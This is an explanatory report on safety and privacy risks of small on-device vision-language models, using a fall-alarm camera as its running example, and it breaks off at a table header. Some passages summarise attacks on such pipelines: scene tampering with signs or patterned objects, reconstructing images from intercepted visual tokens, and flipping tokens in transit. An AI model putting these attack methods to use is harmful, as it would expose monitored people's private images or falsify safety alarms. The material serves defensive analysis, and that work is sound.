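# Safety risks of small on-device vision-language models where privacy matters

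## How a small vision-language model on a device makes a visual decision

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and outputs text. Given a photograph of a kitchen and the question "Is the stove on?", it answers with a word or a sentence. The largest VLMs run in data centres, so users have to send their pictures there. Developers have also built small VLMs, with up to about 3 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), that run on a phone, a camera, a pair of glasses or a robot. *SmolVLM* (Marafioti, Zohar et al., 2025) describes a family of models, the smallest of which has 256 million parameters, needs less than 1 GB of graphics memory and outperforms an 80-billion-parameter model from eighteen months earlier.

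Small on-device models are appealing in private places because a picture of a bedroom, a wound or a passport can stay where the camera took it. Safety concerns arise when a system acts on the model's answer. A visual decision is an action or verdict that a system takes from a model's answer about an image, such as sounding an alarm, stopping a robot or refusing someone entry. A wrong decision can do more harm than a wrong caption. For example, if the system misses a fall, the person can be left on the floor all night.

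For example, a camera might be installed in the living room of an 84-year-old woman who lives alone. Once a minute, a program on the camera or on a small computer beside it asks a VLM, "Is a person lying on the floor?" If the VLM answers yes, the program phones the woman's daughter.

### From the frame to the alarm

The program first resizes the frame, say to 512 by 512 pixels, and passes it to the model's vision encoder, which cuts it into small square patches. For each patch, the encoder computes a list of numbers, called features, that describes what the patch shows and how it fits its surroundings. The compact encoder in SmolVLM uses patches 16 pixels wide, so the frame yields 32 × 32 = 1,024 such lists.

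A language model cannot use these features directly because it works on a sequence of tokens, each normally a word or a piece of a word in numerical form. The projector, a small network between the two larger ones, converts the features into the same form, and the results are called visual tokens. In SmolVLM, a step called pixel shuffle first joins every r by r block of neighbouring features into one, which divides the number of features by r². With r = 4, 1,024 features become 64, and each visual token covers a square of 64 by 64 pixels. A hand showing from behind a sofa may fit inside a single token. Marafioti and colleagues acknowledge that joining many features into one harms tasks that need exact position, such as reading text. Their smaller models still did better with r = 4 than with the r = 2 common in larger models, because a short sequence is easier for a small network to handle.

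The language model receives the visual tokens and the words of the question as one sequence. *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (Pathak and Han, 2026) divides the model's work into two stages: prefill, in which it processes the whole input at once, and decoding, in which it produces the answer one token at a time. For a one-word answer, nearly all the computation goes into processing the image. At each decoding step, the model computes a probability for every token it could produce next, and software picks one, often the most probable. The output is the same word whether "Yes" had a probability of 51 percent or 99 percent, and most alarm programs don't check the probability.

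This layout is close to universal among small models. *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025) lists the ten best models under 4 billion parameters on a public leaderboard, and all ten have an encoder, a projector and a language model trained beforehand on text. A few newer designs drop the separate encoder and let one network process both pixels and words, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?*

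What comes out is text, and a phone call needs a yes or a no. A parser, usually a few lines of ordinary code, makes the conversion. NVIDIA's *Visual Language Models (VLM) with Jetson Platform Services*, the manual for an alarm service on the company's small computers for cameras and robots, documents the usual method. The operator phrases each alert as a yes/no question, a standing instruction tells the model that its response must be "yes" or "no", and the service stores the result as True or False. (The default model there has 13 billion parameters, well above the small class, though the loop is the same.)

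Parsing can fail even when the model's reply contains a complete answer. *MedVision* (2025), a benchmark of measurements on medical images, used a parser that accepted answers only inside a prescribed pair of markers. It rejected between 7.8 and 21.0 percent of replies, depending on the task, and most of the rejected replies contained a complete answer in another format. Yes/no answers are easier to parse, but a strict parser can still reject them. *VisionPsy-Nano* (Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2026) asked four models of about half a billion parameters whether a pan was sitting directly on an oven rack. The correct answer was yes. One model answered "Yes.", another gave a full sentence beginning with "Yes", and two answered "No." A parser that accepts only the single word would reject one of the two correct answers. The programmer also has to choose whether an unreadable reply counts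 as no, which could miss a fall, or as yes, which would alert the daughter even if nobody fell.

In the last step, a rule turns the model's True into an action. A model that checks a camera's view once a minute runs 1,440 times a day, so if it wrongly answers yes 1% of the time, it would produce about 14 false alarms daily. Requiring two or three yes answers in a row helps less than one might expect, because a coat mistaken for a person at 9:00 is still on the floor at 9:01. NVIDIA's service sends at most one alert per 60 seconds by default, which limits the number of messages but doesn't reduce the model's errors.

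*Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (Junca and Junca, 2026) tests a fall screener with a more careful rule, using a thermal camera and a large hosted model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model fills in a short form that includes where the person ended up. If the form records a fall but places the person on furniture, ordinary code overrides the verdict, because sitting down heavily is not a fall. If the verdict stands, a loudspeaker plays "Are you okay?" before anything else happens. These checks don't require a better model and would work just as well with a small one.

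### Why the device forces economies

A phone or camera has to hold the model in memory, run it on a battery or small power supply, and get rid of the heat. A model with 460 million parameters takes up 0.92 GB of memory if each parameter is stored at 16 bits (2 bytes), or 0.23 GB at 4 bits (half a byte).

Quantisation accounts for the difference between the first figure and the second. It stores the weights, which make up nearly all the parameters, with fewer bits. Four bits can label only 16 different values. If the weights in one block run from −0.8 to 0.7, the 16 labels can stand for steps of 0.1, and a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.2. This rounding shifts the weights slightly, which changes the model's answers, though usually by too little to notice. *Vision-Language Models for Edge Networks* (Sharshar, Khan and colleagues, 2025) lists quantisation among the main ways to shrink a VLM, along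 with pruning (removing weights that contribute little) and distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one).

Files for 4-bit models are larger than the calculation suggests. The 460-million-parameter model that Hashmi and colleagues measured takes 886 MB at 16 bits, close to the calculated size, but its "4-bit" versions take 346 to 393 MB. "4-bit" describes only the language model. The encoder and projector stay at 8 bits and take 104 MB. The rest of the excess presumably comes from scale factors and from layers stored at higher precision. On a Pixel 9 phone, running the model on a 512-by-512 image used up to 1,236 MiB of memory, several times the size of the file.

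Yang and colleagues found delay and heat to be harder limits than memory on their three recent test devices, which had 16 GB each. Hashmi and colleagues treat memory as a tight constraint on phones with 6 to 12 GB shared among all running programs. Both can be right about their own devices, and a cheap camera will often have far less memory than either. Heat is harder to avoid when a camera runs the model continuously, and the chip slows itself down to keep from overheating. In its manual, NVIDIA tells users to expect warnings about this at full power and recommends setting the fans to maximum, which few people would do with a device beside their bed.

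Much of the delay comes from the number of visual tokens. In the attention step, where the language model relates tokens to one another, the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. The number of visual tokens depends on a choice about how the picture is processed, and most owners will never hear of that choice.

Many models read large images by dynamic tiling: they cut an image into a number of tiles that depends on its size and shape, encode each tile separately, and add one shrunken view of the whole. Tiling preserves detail that a single shrunken view would lose. For the models that Hashmi and colleagues studied, each view costs 64 tokens, so the total is

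N = 64 × (1 + number of tiles).

The base model first enlarges every image until its longer side measures 2,048 pixels, then cuts it into tiles of 512 by 512. A 512-by-512 frame from the living room therefore becomes 16 tiles plus a view of the whole image, each using 64 tokens, so N = 64 × 17 = 1,088. The enlargement adds no information. A second version of the model keeps such a frame at its original size and processes only the whole view, using 64 tokens. With 17 times fewer tokens, the attention work among them falls by a factor of 17², or 289, which on some phones cuts the wait from minutes to seconds. The base model also uses nearly twice as many tokens for this small frame as for a larger image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, which yields only 8 tiles and 576 tokens.

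Token compression reduces the same computation by dropping or merging visual tokens. Pixel shuffle is one form, and its merging pattern is fixed in advance. Other methods choose tokens separately for each picture, because forty patches of blank wall carry little more information than one. Pathak and Han describe FastV, an early method that discards the tokens receiving little attention after the language model's second layer. It saves a great deal of computing but sometimes discards a patch needed to answer the question. In the picture of the living-room floor, that patch could show the hand behind the sofa.

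A model cannot tell a collapse from a stretch on a yoga mat using one frame, so a designer may want to give it several. NVIDIA's service accepts up to eight frames per question, but NVIDIA recommends no more than four on its smaller boards. At 64 tokens per frame, eight frames take up 512 tokens, but at 1,088 tokens per frame they take up 8,704, which would exceed the base model's input limit of roughly 8,000.

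The easiest way to save computation is to run the model less often. Junca and Junca use a gate, a simple program that monitors for sudden sound and movement and runs the model only when something seems to have happened. They acknowledge that a quiet, slow collapse in an already busy room does not trigger the gate, so the model never processes it.

### A detector for one task, and a model for any question

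Cameras could recognise people long before VLMs existed. A conventional detector learns one task from labelled examples. It returns a box around a shape, a label from a closed list and usually a score, rather than sentences. Its makers can measure how often it gets that task wrong.

A VLM accepts any question, so the daughter can add "Is the stove on?" this afternoon with no new training data. NVIDIA's *Develop Generative AI-Powered Visual AI Agents for the Edge* presents the ability to change the task by changing the prompt as the main attraction. Jetson AI Lab, the company's tutorial site, also claims in its *GTC 2026 Workshop* that a detector can report a cup, while a VLM can report that the cup is about to fall off the table. That is a vendor's account of what its products are for. The added flexibility is real, but nobody has measured how often this model is wrong about the stove in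 this room.

Prompt wording alone can greatly change a model's error rate and its balance between misses and false alarms. The prompt in Junca and Junca's screener included an ordinary-sounding caution that a person who goes out of view has not fallen. Removing it raised the share of staged laboratory falls detected from 69 to 83 percent among people whose recordings were not used to write the prompt. In an occupied home, the model detected all 9 falls visible to the camera, up from 4. However, it also began to classify deliberate lie-downs as falls.

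The same experiment also showed that the older approach, a specialized detector, can fail badly outside the setting it was trained in. Two detectors trained on the laboratory recordings caught nearly every laboratory fall in people they had not trained on, but raised 14.2 and 23.9 false alarms a day in the home. The VLM, with its cautious prompt, raised none in 76 hours of ordinary living. However, the VLM was Gemini 3.8 Flash, a large hosted model, so its result is not evidence that a model with half a billion parameters would do as well.

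Designers can also combine a detector with a VLM. In one workflow that NVIDIA documents, a detector raises the alert and a VLM reviews the clip to filter out false positives. The language model has a narrower role in *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* (2026). A detector reduces each frame to labels, the device immediately discards the frame, and the language model writes the alert from the labels alone. The language model never receives the image, but it also can't answer questions about anything outside the detector's list.

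### Who stands to gain or lose

The woman in the living room has the most at stake. Junca and Junca cite a study of people over 90 in which about 80 percent of those who fell were unable, at least once, to get up without help, and 30 percent of that group lay on the floor for an hour or more. But she also gives up a good deal of privacy, because a camera captures her dressing, arguing and sleeping. It also captures her cleaner and her grandchildren, who probably have not agreed to this.

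The operator is whoever sets the question and receives the alarm, here the daughter, elsewhere a care company or a hospital. The operator gets inexpensive monitoring with no charge per question, but each false alarm takes time and each missed one brings guilt or liability. The operator's interests overlap with those of the person being monitored but aren't identical. A care company with one night nurse for sixty rooms has a reason to prefer a prompt that makes the model cautious about raising alarms, and the residents suffer the consequences when it misses an emergency.

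Phones and home hubs usually run more than one program, so the other software on the device matters. The owner of a second app, or of an advertising library inside it, may benefit from knowing what happens in the room even if that software has no permission to use the camera. Even the model's running time may reveal information about the image.

Finally, a person can alter the scene by putting a printed sheet, a screen or a patterned blanket in front of the lens, which takes no password or access to the device. This person might be a burglar who wants a door camera to report that nobody is there, or the woman herself, who is tired of the loudspeaker.

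The system can fail in three ways. An honest error is a wrong answer to a scene that nobody arranged, such as when the model answers no because a person's dark clothes blend into a dark carpet. Testers can estimate how often this happens by collecting ordinary pictures and counting the errors. A manipulated answer is a wrong answer that somebody caused, for instance by placing a sign reading "mannequin" beside the body. The average error rate on ordinary pictures does not measure this risk, because an attacker looks for the one picture that works. A leak occurs when information about the image reaches someone who should not have it, which can happen even if every answer is correct and every alarm goes out on time. Greater accuracy would reduce honest errors, might reduce manipulated answers, and would not affect leaks.

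## The case for keeping images on the device

Processing images on the device protects privacy because the images are never sent to a server. An attacker cannot steal them from the server, an eavesdropper cannot intercept them on the way to a data centre, and a provider cannot store them or train its next model on them. Hashmi and colleagues, who developed the VisionPsy-Nano models at Tether AI Research, point out that a local model also works offline, avoids the network round trip and adds no serving cost per query. *Efficient Deployment of Vision-Language Models on Mobile Devices* (Guerrero, Pan and Kashyap, 2025) lists nearly the same advantages but leaves out the serving cost.

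### Privacy, cost and speed

The risk of interception is the weakest privacy argument for keeping images on the device, because ordinary encryption already protects a picture in transit. Storage and reuse are harder to guard against. A provider normally has to decrypt the picture to run a model on it, and the user then depends on the provider's promises about how it will be stored and used. Even a sincere provider may be hacked, change its terms or receive a court order. Stored pictures can also reveal more as software improves. Today's software can only caption a bedroom photograph, but in ten years an insurer might use the same photograph to learn something about the sleeper's health.

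Keeping images on the device also means that a break-in to one camera exposes only one living room, whereas a break-in to a provider's storage may expose thousands. The cleaner and the grandchildren benefit as well as the owner. The owner can also roughly check a local design by watching whether the camera uploads anything, but no customer can check what a provider has deleted. All of this assumes that nothing else on the device leaks the picture or facts about it.

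The cost argument is strongest for cameras that run all the time. The living-room camera's model processes 525,600 pictures a year, which would cost about $526 if a hosted model charged a tenth of a cent per picture. Owners of local devices may still pay fees. Chawake (2026) reports in *Apple Intelligence Home camera features need pricey iCloud+ plans* that Apple requires an expensive iCloud+ storage plan for its AI-written descriptions of home camera video, but a subscription alone doesn't indicate where the processing runs.

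Working offline makes the system more reliable. If the router fails, the model can still detect the fall, but the device needs a mobile connection or a loud siren to alert the daughter.

The speed argument for local processing depends on the device. A robot that has to stop before it hits a child can't wait for a reply over a bad connection. On a phone, a small model may need several seconds to process one picture, and a hosted model may well answer sooner if the connection is good.

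### Products, plans and rumours

The usual examples of this design range from software that anyone can download to a camera known only from a podcast.

Developers can download a model for reading documents on phones. Tether published the weights of VisionPsy-Nano in July 2026, along with versions that run on a phone, and Hashmi and colleagues say it is intended for reading documents, forms and charts through a camera. It is a component for developers rather than a consumer product, so someone still has to build the app and decide what happens when the model misreads a form. NVIDIA's alarm service for cameras is also a developer's tool.

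Privacy claims about smart glasses are less well confirmed. Brilliant Labs (2026), in *Smart Glasses, Rebuilt for Privacy*, promises that no raw point-of-view data from its Halo glasses will leave the wearer's phone or glasses. According to Tarre (2026), in *Privacy-first AI smart glasses run models on-device*, the paired phone does much of the computing, and the system converts pictures and sound into encrypted embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content. The promise applies to raw recordings and doesn't cover where the embeddings go.

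Halo may not run everything locally. *Why Brilliant Labs’ Halo may be the Definitive Open-Source AI Leap*, from microwire.news, describes a cloud-based AI agent with a daily limit on free use and a subscription at $19.99 a month. A model running entirely on the wearer's phone would cost the company nothing per question, so the limit suggests that some processing happens on servers, although a company might also set a limit just to sell subscriptions.

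The launch date has moved as well. Wareable expected a limited release of the glasses in late November 2025, Tarre expected them in the first quarter of 2026, and Evertiq's *Brilliant Labs, Alif partner on AI-powered smart glasses* (2026) still described them in the future tense on 23 March 2026. These reports show that a release was planned, but they don't confirm that the glasses have shipped.

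TeleAI, the AI research institute of China Telecom, has built a camera for restrooms and locker rooms, where few people would accept an ordinary one. Version 1.0 removed the visual data at the source and output only a written judgement. In *Privacy-Aware Camera 2.0 Technical Report*, Song, Tian and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this left gaps in the evidence when people disputed what had happened. This is a serious weakness in a device that might report someone for smoking or fighting, since the accused person has no picture to point to either.

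RFID世界网's *苹果摄像头* (2026), an article on a Chinese trade site, dates the camera's launch to February 2026. It says the camera sends alerts for fights, smoking and falls, and that an alert reaches a carer within five seconds if an elderly person collapses in the bathroom, but it cites no test for that figure. According to the article, the system turns each frame into abstract features, strips out faces and clothing, destroys the original and rebuilds a schematic picture from what remains. The system isn't purely local, though. *A Real-Time Privacy-Preserving Behavior Recognition System via Edge-Cloud Collaboration* (Song, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes dividing the work between the camera's side and the cloud. Even if the photograph never reaches a server, some data derived from it may.

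Apple is rumoured to be developing a text-only camera that would process images on the device. Mark Gurman, a Bloomberg reporter, described it on his podcast in autumn 2026, but Apple has not confirmed the product, according to IBTimes Australia's *Apple Reportedly Building AI Home Security Camera That Won't Record Video*. Engadget's *Apple is reportedly building a smart home camera that won't record video* reports that the camera would recognise faces and tell the owner whether the person walking in is someone they know.

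Gurman reports that Apple has pitched its rumored home security camera, which describes events in text instead of recording video, as an alternative to mass surveillance. He concedes, in PetaPixel's *Rumored Home Security Camera From Apple Won't Actually Record Video* (2026), that the police would want the footage after a burglary. The text descriptions could still be misused, though Gurman argues that there is nothing anyone can do with them. A camera that notes every time a resident enters the kitchen has, after a year, compiled a record of that person's movements. Text is far easier to search than video, and a jealous partner could use the record to monitor them.

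### What data protection law requires

Sending an alert instead of a video fits the European legal principle of data minimisation. Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applies this to cameras in its 2020 guidelines on video devices. Operators should first consider whether something less intrusive than a camera would work. If they do need a camera, live monitoring without recording may be enough. A fall alarm depends only on whether somebody is on the floor, which a local model can detect before discarding the frame.

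Designers can also collect less data. RFID世界网 describes a Qualcomm chip with a built-in camera whose resolution is so low that it can detect whether a person is nearby and roughly where their face is, but can't identify them. Junca and Junca's thermal camera also captures less identifying detail than an ordinary one, though their system sends its images to a hosted model. Designers choose separately where to process images and how much the sensor captures, and data minimisation applies to both choices.

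The GDPR applies to automated processing of personal data even when it happens on the device. Processing includes collecting, using and erasing data, so a camera that analyses an image of a recognisable woman and deletes it a second later has processed her data. A written alert about her is also personal data, and stricter rules apply to face recognition that identifies people. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines give a car's parking camera as an example of a camera outside the regulation, provided it is adjusted to capture nothing that could identify a passer-by.

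The GDPR exemption that matters most in homes covers individuals acting for purely personal or household reasons. It may cover the daughter, but it does not cover a care company using the same device. A householder can fall outside it too. František Ryneš, a Czech man, had a camera that filmed his own entrance, the public footpath and the house opposite. He stored the recordings on a hard disk at home, and only he had access to them, but in 2014 the Court of Justice of the EU held that the exemption did not apply because the camera covered public space. The court was interpreting the GDPR's predecessor, but the GDPR keeps the exemption in nearly the same words, so a door camera that covers the pavement needs a lawful basis even if no image leaves the device.

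Keeping images local helps the manufacturer. A company that never receives the images and doesn't decide why the camera runs will usually have few duties over them, though the operator still has its own. Chinese rules favour local designs more directly. They require separate consent for face recognition and, according to RFID世界网, in principle forbid sending the data over the internet.

### Whether small models are good enough

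A private model has little use if it can't read the picture or takes two minutes to answer. The best recent evidence that small models have become usable comes from VisionPsy-Nano, but its developer made all the measurements.

Hashmi and colleagues report that their model averages 62.3 out of 100 over 17 public benchmarks. The base model they started from, which has the same architecture and speed, averages 54.9. Two competing models of similar size, LFM2.5-VL-450M and SmolVLM2-500M, average 59.6 and 52.5. Most of the gain came from broad additional training on images and questions, which raised the average from 54.9 to 60.0. Later stages aimed at specific weaknesses added the rest, and a final stage meant to reduce endless repetition and unsafe answers left the average unchanged. These results are encouraging for keeping images on the device because they show that better training can improve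 a small model without making it larger or slower.

Qwen3.6-27B graded the free-form answers. It had also been the teacher model in training, which could have biased the grades towards its student. Hashmi and colleagues therefore repeated the grading with two OpenAI models, and the student's lead over LFM2.5-VL-450M stayed between 2.7 and 2.9 points. They have also published the weights and test settings, so anyone can check the scores.

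The average gives equal weight to charts, science questions, street scenes and instruction-following, so it is a poor guide to performance on any one job. The full model scores 85.7 on DocVQA, a set of questions about document pages, but 49.8 on InfoVQA, which uses infographics. If an app reads ten fields from a form and gets each right 85.7 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will get all ten right on about 21 percent of forms. That accuracy is good enough to pre-fill a form that the user then checks. Slightly larger models have higher averages, with 66.1 for Qwen3.5-0.8B and 65.9 for InternVL3.5-1B.

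The speed gain comes from Flash, the version that leaves small images at their original size. The times below are in seconds, measured from the question to the first word of the answer with the model already loaded. The base figures also apply to the full VisionPsy-Nano.

| Phone | Base, 512 × 512 image | Flash, 512 × 512 image | Base, 2,048 × 1,024 image | Flash, 2,048 × 1,024 image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
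| Pixel 9 | 138.3 | 6.1 | 70.3 | 40.9 |
| Galaxy S23 | 116.7 | 5.9 | 53.4 | 39.6 |
| Galaxy S25 Ultra | 58.8 | 2.6 | 33.2 | 19.3 |
| iPhone 15 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 5.8 | 2.6 |

The living-room camera design works only with the improvement. On Pixel 9 hardware, the base model would still be processing one frame when the next two were due, while Flash would run for about six seconds in every minute. Document reading benefits less, because Hashmi and colleagues recommend the full model for dense documents. With that model, a Pixel 9 owner waits about 70 seconds for a 2,048 × 1,024 photograph of a page. The developer attributes the iPhone's large advantage mostly to more mature software, so Android phones could catch up without new chips.

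The headline score and response time also come from different models. The full version scores 62.3, but Flash, which answers in 6.1 seconds, scores 61.4. Both scores come from full-precision weights, whereas the phones ran a 4-bit format that lowers Flash's score by about 2.5 points. A fair estimate for Flash running on a Pixel 9 is therefore about 59, which is still better than the base model at full precision.

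### Heat, battery and frozen screens

The Flash timings are medians of three runs after a warm-up, too few to show what happens to a phone that runs a model all day. Guerrero and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL recorded processor load, temperature and power on a OnePlus 13R while it answered questions about images. They tested two models with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, all older and much larger than VisionPsy-Nano.

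The 7-billion-parameter model kept about six of the phone's eight processor cores fully busy. Within 15 seconds the chip heated from about 40 °C to between 88 and 90 °C, and the phone drew about 10 watts. A different program running the same model took 174 seconds instead of 82, a difference no accuracy benchmark measures, and heated the chip to between 92 and 95 °C.

One of the 3-billion-parameter models, MobileVLM, also ran on the main processor and reached 70 to 72 °C. The other, Imp, ran on the graphics chip, stayed at or below 60 °C and drew only 1.3 watts. Guerrero and colleagues estimate that at one question a minute, which is also the living-room camera's rate, the battery would last about eight hours with the 7-billion-parameter model and almost two days with Imp.

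Running the model on the graphics chip caused a different problem. The chip also draws the screen, so when the model used all of its capacity, the phone became sluggish and the screen sometimes froze. A phone that freezes while checking for a fall may not be able to call for help. The phone's neural processor, which is designed for this kind of computation, was idle in every run.

These results show the kind of problem to expect more reliably than its size. Guerrero and colleagues tested only one phone, and their paper is inconsistent about its chip, its memory (12 GB in one place, 16 GB in another) and some of the total times. A model with 460 million parameters should run cooler than one with 3 billion, but the maker of an always-on camera would still need to measure heat over days of continuous use.

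## The case against letting the small model decide alone

People who agree that pictures of a bedroom should stay private can still object to relying only on a small VLM to determine what they show. They can argue that a model that fits on the device makes too many mistakes for this, and that designers can protect the pictures in other ways.

*PerceptionGuard* (Muthineni, 2026) offers some evidence that small on-device models are too weak to decide alone. It compares a 4-billion-parameter model on a phone with GPT-4o, a hosted model that is now old. On VizWiz, a collection of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, the phone model reached about 62 percent of GPT-4o's accuracy. On DocVQA it reached about 58 percent of GPT-4o's accuracy, which looks low because Hashmi and colleagues report 85.7 out of 100 on that benchmark for a model about a ninth of the size.

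According to Muthineni, models of 2 to 4 billion parameters perceive well enough but can't reliably reason over several documents or long evidence. A fall alarm doesn't need that kind of reasoning, but it does need a very low error rate because it checks for falls every minute. Any alternative to letting the small model decide alone therefore has to make fewer mistakes while keeping the image private.

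### A detector that discards the picture

One alternative is to do without the language model. *Stereo Vision-Based Fall Prediction and Detection using Human Pose Estimation* (Ramesh, Rathika and colleagues, 2026) describes a fall detector built on the AMD Kria K26, a small computer board. Its camera records a colour frame and a depth frame, in which each pixel holds a distance. One network draws a box around each person in the colour frame, and the program then discards that frame. A second network uses the depth frame to estimate the positions of 15 joints. A third classifies the joint positions over several frames as "fall" or "no fall".

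The system processes up to 4.5 frames a second, while the living-room VLM takes a minute to process one. The system can therefore track the fall itself, but the VLM must classify a still image of someone lying down.

The detector is easy to test because it has only two possible outputs. Ramesh and colleagues ran the third network on 1,876 labelled frames. It recognised 401 of the 453 fall frames and raised 6 false alarms on the other 1,423, for an accuracy of 96.9 percent. Each network also has its own score, so a tester can tell which one failed.

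Those counts describe the network before quantisation. Ramesh and colleagues converted it to 8-bit numbers to run it on the board, and its accuracy fell to 75.85 percent. A program that answered "no fall" to every frame would get the same score, because 1,423 of the 1,876 frames show no fall. The match may be a coincidence, but they publish no breakdown of the quantised network's errors that would show whether it detected any falls.

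In a test recording of a fall, the first network found the person in only 125 of 175 frames. Many of the misses came towards the end, when the person was falling or in an awkward posture. After the fall, the system went back to reporting "no fall", perhaps because lying on the floor looks like sleeping.

Ramesh and colleagues caught these failures because the task was narrow enough to measure, which is a good argument for single-task detectors in general. But their detector isn't ready to protect anyone, and a good laboratory score wouldn't be enough to show that it was, given the false alarms that Junca and Junca's two detectors raised in a real home. A single-task detector is also less flexible for its owner, because the daughter can't simply add a question about the stove.

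### Sending a protected form of the picture

Another option is split inference, in which the device runs the first part of a model and a server or phone runs the rest. The picture stays on the device, which sends only the numbers or words computed from it. If the receiving model is large, it makes better decisions than the small model would alone.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, designed such a system for smart glasses. It works in five steps:

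1. The glasses shrink the picture to at most 28,224 pixels, the area of a square 168 pixels wide.
2. A vision encoder on the glasses turns it into visual tokens, each a list of 2,048 numbers.
3. A small trained network alters every token to remove clues to private facts while keeping what ordinary questions need. Li and colleagues took this step from TGAP, an earlier method.
4. The glasses compress each altered token u to 256 numbers and round them to 8 bits. The scale is s = max|u| / 127, taken over the whole picture, and each number is sent as round(u / s). If the largest value is 2.54, then s = 0.02, and 0.513 travels as 26.
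5. The receiving device, called the reader, expands the numbers to their original width and answers the question with an unmodified language model.

To measure leakage, Li and colleagues tested how well the reader could guess where the person who posted each picture lived, as well as their income, sex and interests. With unprotected tokens, the reader correctly answered 59.3 percent of ordinary questions and 48.2 percent of private ones. The figures were 60.8 and 39.3 percent with TGAP at higher resolution, and 52.1 and 34.8 percent with SAGE. Compared with unprotected tokens, SAGE therefore reduced usefulness by about 7 points and disclosure by about 13.

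Li and colleagues emphasise a stricter count, the share of replies that contain the private fact word for word, which fell from 36.7 to 10.9 percent. The looser count is a better guide to what a curious server could learn. Even that count can mislead, because a system may reveal few private facts simply because it interprets images poorly. One compressed alternative they tested revealed 8.8 percent of the private facts but answered only 23.2 percent of the ordinary questions.

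On real smart glasses, SAGE's processing took 9.7 seconds per picture, down from 16.0 with TGAP, and sending the result to a phone took about 0.01 seconds. The reader model then needs more time to produce its answer. SAGE also hasn't yet provided a stronger judge, since its main reader has 3 billion parameters and is itself a small VLM. With a 9-billion-parameter reader, SAGE's compression lowered ordinary accuracy from 51.8 to 37.0 percent.

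PerceptionGuard lets the designer choose which of three representations of a picture to send to GPT-4o. An embedding comes straight from the vision encoder. A scene graph is a structured list of objects, their attributes and positions, and any text in the picture. A redacted caption is a sentence or two describing the scene, without names, faces or identifiable places. GPT-4o then answers from the representation it receives.

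| What leaves the phone | VizWiz accuracy, % of cloud | DocVQA score, % of cloud | Membership attack (0.5 = guessing) | Similarity of rebuilt picture (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The picture | 100 | 100 | 0.89 | not applicable |
| Embedding, with defences | 97 | 96 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Scene graph, with defences | 93 | 91 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Redacted caption | 78 | 82 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Nothing | 62 | 58 | not applicable | not applicable |

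When the phone sends less detail, an attacker recovers less, but the answers get worse. The membership attack tests only whether an attacker can tell that a picture was in a training set. The woman in the living room has more reason to worry that an attacker could learn she is ill, which the attack does not test. Muthineni points out that a scene graph listing a hospital bed, an IV stand and a prescription bottle reveals a medical situation without naming anybody. For clinical and legal documents, he recommends considering processing only on the device, even if accuracy suffers.

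The phone's model also has to write the scene graph, so its mistakes are passed on to the server. In Muthineni's tests, the scene graphs contained 84 percent of the labelled objects, and about 7 percent of the text characters were wrong. If those character errors were independent, a ten-digit number would be copied correctly only about half the time (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48). A larger model can reason better about the scene graph, but it can't restore a person the small model left out. Embeddings avoid this problem, but they are the easiest of the three to turn back into a picture.

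The exact figures warrant caution. Muthineni is the sole author, and he simulated the deployment. He reports a total delay of 250 to 380 milliseconds for scene graphs that average 380 tokens. The phone would have to generate at least 1,000 tokens a second to achieve this, far faster than phones run models of this size. He also says three cases met a target of reducing the membership score by 0.15, although the reductions were 0.11, 0.05 and 0.02.

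In *Privacy Preserving Semantic Communications in Wireless Edge Networks with Vision Language Models*, Chang, Chen and Zhang (2026) propose removing the private part of a picture before the device sends it. The device first sends an encrypted description, which the server checks against a store of private objects. If there is a match, the device removes that region and sends the rest of the picture, and the server uses its stored examples to fill in the missing region. In simulation, this cut leakage to an eavesdropper by more than half.

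The method gives no protection against the server, which already holds pictures of the private object. It would also work poorly for a fall alarm. In one of the paper's examples the private object is a cat called Vicky, but in the living room it would be the woman, and the server has to judge her posture. A server that paints her in from old pictures might show her standing when she has fallen.

### Rebuilding or altering what was sent

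Split inference protects privacy only if the receiver can't reconstruct the picture. *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tests such reconstruction on four families of VLMs, with each model's layers spread over several people's computers. The attacker receives the numbers passed between layers but knows nothing about the parts of the model on other machines.

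The attack works because each list of numbers comes mostly from one patch of the picture. The attacker runs its own pictures through the system, trains a network to turn the numbers back into pixels, and assembles the patches. This gave faithful copies from the early layers. For deeper layers, which keep less detail, Luo and colleagues used an image generator to make a new picture with roughly the same content. The numbers they attacked weren't protected by a step like SAGE's, so their results count against plain split inference more than against SAGE. But Li and colleagues, who name reconstruction as a threat, tested only the reader's answers to questions.

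How much an attacker can recover also depends on the model's design. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) reports an attempt to read an access code from visual tokens. With Gemma4, which has no separate vision encoder, the correct code was among the attacker's top guesses in 21 of 24 cases. With Qwen3-VL, which has an encoder, the attacker succeeded in none. An encoder that blurs small text may therefore give some protection, although a better attack might still succeed.

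Sending fewer tokens doesn't always prevent leaks. *Don't Send What You Don't Need* (2026) drops tokens that the question doesn't require. On VQA-RAD, a set of medical images, the heaviest pruning cut an attacker's accuracy from about 99 percent to between 53 and 65 percent, but the attacker was only guessing whether the question was open or closed, which reveals little about the patient. On another set, SLAKE, the attacker was guessing whether the image was a CT, an MRI or an X-ray, and the leak persisted.

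Tests can also overstate how well such defences work. *Position Matters* (2026) points out that shuffling or dropping tokens breaks an assumption behind conventional inversion attacks, so defeating those attacks is weak evidence that a defence would stop an attacker who accounts for the change.

An attacker may prefer to make the model answer wrongly. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Token Manipulation Attacks on Cloud-Edge Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, intercepted the visual tokens on their way to the server and changed 10 percent of them. Reversing the sign of every number in a token, one of the simplest changes, did the most damage. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack, when the attacker chose the tokens expected to do the most harm. MMBench is a general test of answering questions about images, and OCRBench tests reading text.

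| Model | MMBench, before → after (%) | OCRBench, before → after (%) |
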